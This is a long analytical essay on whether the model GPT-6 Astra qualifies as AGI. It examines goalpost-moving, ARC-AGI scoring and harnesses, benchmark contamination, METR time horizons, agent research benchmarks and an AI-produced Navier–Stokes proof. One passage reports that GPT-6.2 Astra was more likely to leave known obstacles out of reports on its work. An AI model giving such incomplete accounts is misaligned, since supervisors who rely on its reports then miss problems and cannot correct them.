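A reader of the bet complained that its tasks on books, screenplays and discoveries come close to superintelligence. A system that did the other seven tasks perfectly would still lose the bet. Marcus and Brundage acknowledge that four of the ten tasks are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. They say only that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality, which is reasonable, but a system that falls short could still be general.

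Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of general systems and 0.1% of narrow ones could make a Nobel-quality discovery. By Bayes' rule, success would raise a system's chance of being general from 10% to about 85%, while failure would lower it only to 9.6%. Failure to follow an ordinary film would be much stronger evidence against generality, because nearly every adult can do that.

Before Astra's release, Marcus wrote that he would be surprised if it scored even five out of ten. A low score would support his doubts only if Astra failed some of the ordinary tasks.

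*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the business research firm Forrester, accuses him of moving the goalposts. It says he helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, then shifted the debate to the ten tasks in his bet. But he agreed the bet ten months before that definition appeared. Still, the bet is much stricter than the definition, and he could avoid the accusation by saying which of the two Astra has to meet.

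Benjamin Todd complains more broadly in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* that Marcus listed new failures after models overcame the ones on his earlier lists. That may be true of particular examples, but in 2014 Marcus proposed testing whether AI could understand a film, and he was still using that test ten years later.

### Conditions for a fair change

*Summits and Goalposts* borrows the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos's distinction between changes to a theory that predict something new and changes that only account for past observations. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune there. Defenders of the older theory that everything circles the Earth had kept adding small circles to the planets' paths, which predicted nothing new. A critic of AI who changes the test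 should likewise be able to predict what the machine will fail at next. The essay gives the successive ARC tests as an example of doing this well.

The cases above suggest some further conditions. The reason for changing the test shouldn't assume that the machine lacks intelligence, and it is more convincing if someone gave it before the result. Anyone who would have treated a failure as evidence against the machine's intelligence has to treat a pass as evidence for it. If the question is whether AI has reached *human* level, people with ordinary abilities should be able to pass the new test.

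Marcus partly meets these conditions on mathematics. Since at least January 2025 he has argued that mathematics and programming are special cases, because software can check the answers and produce endless practice problems. He made this argument before Astra, and it implies that progress will be slower where nothing can check the answers. But in 2023 he wrote that no decent AGI would get long sums wrong. Since he counted bad arithmetic against language models, he should now give them some credit for good mathematics.

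Marcus made that remark while accusing Shane Legg of moving the goalposts. Legg had defined AGI by typical human performance, much as he later defined minimal AGI. Marcus compared this to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven, and said that a machine should be as dependable as a calculator. People are not that dependable, so this is the wrong standard for human-level intelligence, though it is a sensible one for a product.

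Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria in August 2025, a year before Astra. They include learning, collaboration and building tools. But its lowest stage of AGI requires a system to be effective only "within a specific domain" and under close supervision, so a system could reach this stage without being general. That conflicts with Forrester's own definition, which requires software that can pursue goals across domains.

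Huang and Brockman didn't name a test beforehand or explain why the one in OpenAI's charter was unsuitable. Chen and colleagues are much more careful, but by their own account, models had already reached two of their three levels of evidence when they published them. They also have an answer to many of the models' failures. They could hold themselves to the standard they set for critics by naming a failure that would make them withdraw their conclusion.

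## What tests of learning in new situations show

The ARC series, which François Chollet began in 2019, aims to set a test of intelligence before machines can pass it. It measures whether a system can learn something new about as efficiently as a person. In March 2026 the best AI models scored under 1% on the latest version, a result consistent with the sceptics' view. Six months later Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

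### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to judging AI by its skill at particular tasks, such as board games, because developers can reach any level of skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, which hides how well the system handles other tasks. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks. A fair comparison of two systems has to account for the built-in knowledge each started with, how much experience it needed, and how far the tasks differ from that experience.

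Suppose two people score 80% in a Portuguese exam. One already spoke Spanish and studied for a year, while the other spoke only Korean and studied for three months. The second is clearly the better learner, despite their equal marks. A language model has read far more than any person could, so a high mark on familiar material shows what it can do but very little about how well it learns.

Chen and colleagues, by contrast, judge a system only by what it can do, however long it took to learn. The ARC Prize Foundation follows Chollet and defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

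### From coloured grids to games

Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. In a simple made-up example, closed outlines turn yellow inside, while outlines with a gap stay empty. People need about 30 seconds per task, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Every task is unique, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

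ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids but combines several steps in each task, which takes people about five minutes. A task might show shapes with different numbers of holes, beside a small key that pairs each number with a colour. The test-taker would have to work out what the key is for, count the holes, recolour each shape, and then move all the red ones to the edge.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. One public game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to find out by experiment what the controls do, how the guards behave and what ends the level. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The designers published 25 games and kept 110 private, half of them for testing commercial models.

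### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

For each level that an AI finishes, the score depends on how many actions it took:

level score = (human baseline ÷ AI's actions)²

The baseline is the median number of actions among first-time human players who finished that level. If the baseline is 10 and the AI takes 20, the AI scores 25%. If the AI takes 100, it scores 1%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* caps the score for a level at 115%, so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. Only moves in the game count, so time spent thinking doesn't lower the AI's score.

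Later levels carry more weight. Suppose an AI plays a game of five levels, matches the baseline on the first three, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) ÷ (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 7 ÷ 15, or about 47%

The total is the average over all games.

In *momom2's Shortform*, a forum commenter calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a measure that would produce it. Squaring the ratio of human to AI actions does magnify the gap, but it can't explain the scores of March 2026. ARC Prize stops an AI at five times the human number of actions, so an AI that finished every level at that limit would still score 4%. The best model scored 0.50%, so it can't have finished levels worth more than an eighth of the total.

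### Why the average person scores far below 100%

The commenter's complaint about the human figure is stronger. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. About ten members of the public tried each game. The designers kept it if at least two of those people finished every level, and otherwise revised or dropped it.

The results for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, while only two of fourteen finished another. If every player had an independent 42% chance of finishing a game, the chance that at least two out of ten would do so is

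1 − 0.58^10 − 10 × 0.42 × 0.58^9, or about 96%

A game that most people fail will therefore usually count as one that people can solve.

The baseline also leaves out everyone who failed to finish the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but this one is consistent with the completion rate. There is a similar gap on ARC-AGI-2, where at least two people solved each task, but the average person scores 60%, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

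An AI that scores close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 therefore scores well above the average person. The private games are harder than the public ones for people too, so even Astra's 62.7% on the private games is probably higher than an average person's score.

### The rise in scores

Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best ARC-AGI-1 score rose only from 20% to about 34%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). The breakthrough came from models that reason at length before they answer. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* reports that in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored above 85% with a large computing budget and nearly 76% with a smaller one.

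Scores fell sharply again on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize (2025) reported 0% for language models without a reasoning stage. One prize-winning system's score fell from 53.5% on the old test to 3% on the new one, according to The Decoder, and o3 did no better. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition reached 24%.

The full version of ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. In the first reported scores, published in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first with 0.37%. The foundation then made the human baseline easier to match, and in its April paper Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first with 0.50%. The table shows later scores on the private games used for commercial models.

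| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares the model's actions with people's. At its highest reasoning setting and with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understands a game, it plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected a gap in efficiency to remain even after machines could finish the games.

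Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. In a separate trial that let it run programs, it wrote software for each game. For tu93, it began with a program to find a way through the maze, then added rules for combat and a model of the patrols. This looks much more like working out the rules than trying moves at random.

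People are still far cheaper. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, whereas ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished. ARC Prize counted cost as part of efficiency when it launched ARC-AGI-2, but the ARC-AGI-3 score covers only actions.

IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists several newer models that were on the market by the end of November, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. With the adapter, Astra scores so close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3 that the test can barely measure any improvement over it.

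### What the two harnesses measure

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model receives the game and can carry forward the notes it writes in its replies, but the harness discards its private reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning and uses compaction, which shortens a long history so that the model can continue from it.

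OpenAI had complained in July that the standard test setup made GPT-5.6 Sol work out the game afresh at every move and deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when its reasoning was kept and compaction was turned on.

Astra's results at different reasoning settings support this diagnosis. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning switched off. With the standard harness, it scored 62.7% at the highest setting and 17.5% at the lowest but, strangely, 35.2% with reasoning off. One possible explanation is that a model without private reasoning reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

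ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. It also had good reason to distrust custom harnesses. Before the launch, it tested one that researchers at Duke University had developed using a few of the public games. With that harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The researchers had evidently built in a strategy that suited some games, and they deserve the credit for it.

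The adapter contains no such strategy and uses only features that OpenAI offers to any developer for any long task. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. This distinction matters when comparing companies. Many reports, including TNW's own, compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's figure came from the standard harness. On that harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

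The adapter makes the comparison between AI and people fairer because it lets the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The human testers had no notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier.

Models receive the games as grids of numbers, whereas people see a picture. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that models could still perceive the games well enough, since the right harness let them win some. But a paper from November, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), concludes that performance depends on perception, not planning. If poor perception or lost memory caused much of the failure, the March scores of under 1% were weaker evidence of an inability to learn than they seemed.

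### Did ARC Prize move the standard?

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, three months after o3 passed the 85% mark on ARC-AGI-1. Although the timing invites suspicion of moving the goalposts, Chollet had a reason for the change that didn't depend on denying that o3 was intelligent. More efficient systems could already score 81% on ARC-AGI-1, and some of them relied on brute force, which was independent evidence that a narrow system could do well on the test.

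ARC-AGI-3 is easier to defend against the charge of moving the goalposts. Its development began in early 2025, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3*, and the foundation released a preview that July, when nearly every system was still failing the new ARC-AGI-2. Two later changes to the scoring also raised machines' scores, by about half a percentage point in total. The baseline moved from the second-best player to the median player, and the maximum score for a level rose from 100% to 115%.

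The designers were less consistent about what success would prove. According to The Decoder, they wrote at the time of the preview about the difference between people and machines: "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." Taken literally, this means that failure is evidence against AGI, but not that success would prove it. ARC Prize says it repeated at the full launch that a top score would not be proof of AGI. Chollet claimed only that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI.

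Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* attributes the promise in its headline to the foundation, ARC Prize. When ARC Prize published its results from human test-takers, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." A reader could fairly conclude that an AI that beat those results would be AGI.

After Astra did so, Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation's definition of AGI hasn't changed, and 135 small games are a tiny sample of "any skill a human can" acquire. The paper also calls the remaining gap a "moving target", so a new test is to be expected.

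The foundation doesn't appear to have announced an ARC-AGI-4. It says it is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. That would be a bigger change than any so far, because *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of ARC as "easy for humans, hard for AI", and most people can't improve an AI system. An AI could fail such a test and still be at ordinary human level.

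### Contaminated and unreliable benchmarks

A benchmark is contaminated if a model has trained on its questions or on very similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this can happen even when the test stays secret. A developer asks a model to invent and solve tasks like the public ones, checks the answers with a program, trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats the process. After millions of such tasks, little in the secret test is new to the model.

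The foundation believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not anyone intended it. Its main example comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which called the number 3 green and 6 magenta. Those are the correct colours in ARC's code, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This shows that the model's training data included ARC material, but not necessarily the secret tasks, because the public ones use the same colours.

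OpenAI could have trained Astra on thousands of games that resemble ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize doesn't say whether it did. If so, Astra's low action counts would partly reflect earlier practice, which Chollet's definition takes into account but the score doesn't. The designers made it harder to benefit from such practice by giving the private games different mechanics from the public ones. They also checked whether one short program could solve two games, which would suggest the games were too alike. Practice would therefore have to teach something fairly general about how to learn a game. Many of the human testers had presumably played video games too.

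Tests can also be faulty. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, suggests that some ARC-AGI-2 tasks may have two or three equally good answers, of which the designers accept only one, so even a perfect solver would have to guess. The post suggests this tentatively, since difficulty could also explain why most people failed a task.

Figures that companies publish about their own models warrant more caution. TNW reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch page and found five changed results. The hallucination rate listed for Astra, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replied that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch.

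Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavily optimised prompts. That is a weak explanation for its ARC-AGI-3 score, because ARC Prize ran those tests itself. Five AI companies sponsor the benchmark, but ARC Prize has set up an independent academic panel to audit its testing.

### Astra and the other proposed tests of AGI

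Brockman and Huang named no test for AGI, so the AGI Society, which is linked to a conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026) states that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, and that nobody had yet tried Astra on some of the proposed tests.

The Society relies on results from earlier GPT models for both the Turing test and the Lovelace test, in which a system has to create something its designers can't explain from its design. The Lovelace test is hard to apply to language models because their designers can't fully explain even ordinary answers.

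ARC-AGI-3 gives the clearest direct result. It resembles an older proposal by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which uses automatically generated interactive environments. But success on one test is only indirect evidence of how a system would do on the other.

Several proposals require a body, including the coffee test, the robot student test, and research on household robots and self-driving cars. A language model that works through a screen can't take most of these, but that counts against it only if AGI includes physical skill. Nils Nilsson's employment test, which requires a machine to do the jobs that people are paid to do, is partly within Astra's reach. Astra's AutomationBench score is relevant, but the benchmark covers individual workflows, and a job also involves deciding which work needs doing.

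The Society also includes Morris and colleagues' levels, which can't be used to reach a verdict until someone chooses the tasks, and the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet. It warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. For instance, a more capable internal model at OpenAI produced a proposed solution to a famous mathematical problem, and Astra only helped to verify it. The warning is useful because the claim in September was that one system had become general.

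### Which sceptical claims survive

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are strong evidence against the claim that systems built on language models can only recombine what they have read. No text described the private games, and Astra had to work out their rules by playing. The results also count against ARC Prize's statement in March that such models still depended on training on particular tasks. A sceptic could defend either claim by showing that OpenAI had trained Astra on close copies of the games.

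The narrower claim that larger models and more data are not enough has held up better. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that even in March 2026 the newest language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 without a reasoning stage. Gary Marcus can fairly take credit for doubting that scaling alone would be enough. But developers overcame the problem by adding reasoning and memory to language models rather than abandoning them.

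Joscha Bach's complaint about inefficient learning still applies to Astra's training, which required an enormous amount of it, but not to how Astra learns the rules of a small game, which takes it fewer actions than most people need. Astra also hasn't been shown to keep what it learns. The standard harness carries notes forward only within a game, so the test doesn't measure whether a lesson from one game would still help a month later. Continual learning therefore remains an open problem.

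The objection that a general intelligence must work out what is worth doing still partly holds. Astra had to discover what counted as winning, which is more than following a clear instruction. But its prompt included an instruction to win, and each game has a fixed goal that its designer chose.

ARC-AGI-3 provides little evidence for or against Yann LeCun's claim about physical understanding. Its games use simple ideas such as gravity and bouncing, but a model can handle these on a coloured grid without being able to tell whether a filmed event is physically possible. The test also does not settle Toby Walsh's prediction that Astra will fail at something trivial for an eight-year-old, because adults failed more than half of their attempts at the public games.

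Wendy Hall's complaint that AI makes things up when it lacks an answer also still holds. According to TNW, the research firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra's hallucination rate on its knowledge test was 51%, down from 92% for the previous model. OpenAI's own benchmark gave 4.2%. The two tests evidently measure different things, and OpenAI didn't disclose how many questions its benchmark contained.

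## What long and original work shows

Learning a small game is very different from finishing a week's work or having an original idea. The best-known measure of AI performance on long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. The strongest evidence on original ideas is the mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. One of the longer tasks is to make a program for testing financial trades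 run 30 times faster, which is rated at eight hours.

METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

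odds of success = (*h* ÷ *t*)^β

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *h* and β are numbers fitted to each model. When *t* equals *h*, the model has even odds of success, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are four to one.

If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a β of 0.86, its 80% horizon is about 3.2 hours. If the same curve held at very high reliability, the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of under five minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure them.

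A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model can't reach a long horizon by doing many short tasks in a row, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

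### The results to late 2026

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

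The first five figures come from a table METR (2026) published in January. They may be slightly too high, since METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figure for Astra, summarising a report in The Information on METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal also reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and early 2025 it doubled about every seven months.

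The recent figures are much less certain than the table suggests. To find the point at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of them. In January its set of 228 tasks included only 31 that take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May METR added a notice that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A month later METR (2026) had no firm figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the result depended heavily on how it counted attempts that broke the rules of a task.

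The November update added much longer tasks, which gives the estimate of a working week for Astra a better basis. But it is hard to estimate how long such tasks take. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that even in the January set, 29% of the task lengths were experts' estimates. They also reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but a doubling doesn't always represent the same amount of progress.

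### Is a 50% success rate too low?

Gary Marcus objects that a graph requiring only 50% success does not measure reliability, which he considers the main weakness of these systems. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he adds that the graph covers only software, and that a software engineer may oversee projects lasting months or years. He is right that requiring a higher success rate gives much shorter horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at 4 hours.

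A defender could argue that an AI that succeeds half the time is still useful if someone can quickly tell success from failure, because it can try again. Retrying helps only on tasks the model can sometimes complete, however. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on that last third, five attempts would raise its overall success rate from 50% to about 66%, compared with 97% if every attempt at every task were an independent coin toss.

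This pattern also bears on Yann LeCun's argument that errors compound. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether an agent's chance of success falls exponentially as tasks get longer. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The measured gap is wider, so models fail at some short tasks and manage some very long ones. Their success depends a good deal on the kind of task, not just the number of steps.

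### Whole jobs

METR's tasks have complete instructions, and a program can mark the results. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used tasks closer to paid work. It gave AI agents the briefs and files from 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as architecture, video and product design. Human judges then decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

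GPT-5 had been out for two months by then and could already do half of METR's three-to-four-hour software tasks. The low score is therefore good evidence that software results don't automatically carry over to other jobs. We can infer little from it about Astra, which came out almost a year later.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests office work on a computer. Most of its tasks require an agent to carry information between programs or websites, and an agent averages more than 250 steps per task, compared with fewer than 30 in the first version. According to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), the benchmark has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a person about 1.6 hours. The paper describes both binary accuracy, which counts a task only if the agent gets everything right, and partial accuracy, which averages the marks for the parts it gets right.

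Partial and binary accuracy can differ widely. An agent that did nine tenths of every task but missed the last step would have a partial accuracy of 90% and a binary accuracy of zero. If Astra's 72.6% is a binary score, it finished about 78 of the 108 tasks, but if the score is partial, it could have finished far fewer. An employer would care about the difference because finding the missing tenth of a job can take nearly as long as doing the whole job.

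### Research without people

Research is a harder test because the worker has to decide what to try as well as carry it out. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They couldn't have read the answers, since the papers were unpublished. The papers' authors graded the results, and they knew the questions better than any outside reviewer would.

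The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both papers. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may prefer their own approach to an unfamiliar one. The agents also ran on models older than Astra. Still, the same gap between engineering and research judgement has since appeared elsewhere.

METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results fit Marcus's argument that progress will be slower where software can't check the answers.

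OpenAI's figures from its own laboratories complicate that argument. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure. If success depended only on having checkable answers, agents should have done better on the coding tasks than on the communication tasks. The communication tasks may have been easier, or graded more leniently.

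OpenAI itself concludes that "humans are still central to AI development". It warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise in success may not come entirely from better models. Work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A supervisor who reads only the agent's report may miss the problem.

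OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had come from. Those who work on safety and on the later stages of training said people had come up with all of them, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the findings. Some pre-training specialists had worked out solutions with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Staff generally thought they were still better than agents at choosing which ideas to pursue, though one was not at all sure that this would last.

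### Why a working week can shrink to a few hours

METR's figures imply that Astra succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person a working week. At OpenAI, agents succeed about half the time on tasks that take two to four hours. Naam takes this gap as proof that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work.

Much of the gap may come from whose time is measured. METR measures how long a task takes someone new to it, such as a contractor or a new hire. In a small experiment on METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems than the people who maintained the code. At that rate, a contractor's 40-hour week of work would take an experienced insider roughly two to eight hours. OpenAI's result falls within that range if its estimates refer to its own researchers' time.

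The explanation works less well at higher reliability. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, even after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible or ambiguous requests. If Astra's 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon, as it was for earlier models, the same conversion gives between 22 minutes and two hours, which is above both companies' figures. Agents seem to fail at short real tasks more often than METR's tasks would suggest, probably because real requests are less complete and harder to check.

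METR also spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic uses AI in its research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but people remained in control and AI contributed largely as a research assistant.

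Employees who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. That may be an exaggeration, but it doesn't contradict the smaller figure, because a laboratory that did half its work 12 times faster and the rest at the old speed would be only about 1.8 times faster overall. Outsiders can't examine this well, because Anthropic had METR redact important evidence. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that greater spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

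All of these figures describe research that involved people. They are evidence that AI makes researchers faster, which could bring AGI closer but does not show that it is already here.

### Hassabis's test for originality

Demis Hassabis sets a higher standard than finishing a research project. He thinks posing a good conjecture is harder than proving one, and a true AGI should be able to do both. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians believe but have not proved. Anyone can write down an unproved statement, such as a guess about the millionth digit of some number, but a good conjecture connects things that seemed unrelated or gives other people a reason to develop new methods.

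To test for this kind of creativity in physics, he has suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The examiners would know the correct theory, but the model could not have read it. The model could also check its work against Mercury's orbit, which astronomers already knew shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity accounts for the difference.

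The test would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use for training, so a failure might show only that the model had too little training data. A single modern textbook in that data, or a question that hinted at curved space, would ruin the experiment. By 1911 Einstein had also already seen that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects and that gravity should bend light. A model that went on to reach general relativity would have done something extraordinary, but it would have built on those ideas.

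Passing the test would be very strong evidence of originality. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 failed it, so an AI system could fail too and still have ordinary human ability.

### The mathematics of 2026

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Astra scored 98% on the hardest level, according to OpenAI's launch page. The result shows that Astra can solve problems that would occupy a specialist for a long time. But people chose the problems, and chose ones whose answers a program can check.

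The most striking claim came five days after Astra's launch, from a different, unreleased OpenAI system. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents what the company says is a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years nobody had known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit. OpenAI's system produced a proof that it can, describing a vortex that tightens and spins ever faster while its total energy stays finite.

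About 10,000 OpenAI agents worked on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. If all of them ran throughout, they used about a hundred years of machine time in total. Another AI model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean so that a computer could check it. If the proof is right, AI agents can complete a very large piece of intellectual work, at least when they can check their progress along the way.

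Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved, though it reported the controversy. Two weeks later, mathematicians quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) said they believed the proof was technically correct. The Lean version is a strong reason to trust the individual steps, but it can't show that the statement it proves is the one the Clay Institute asked about. Nobody appears to have published a complete independent check by December. The institute could not have approved the proof by then, because its rules require two years to pass after a solution appears in a suitable journal.

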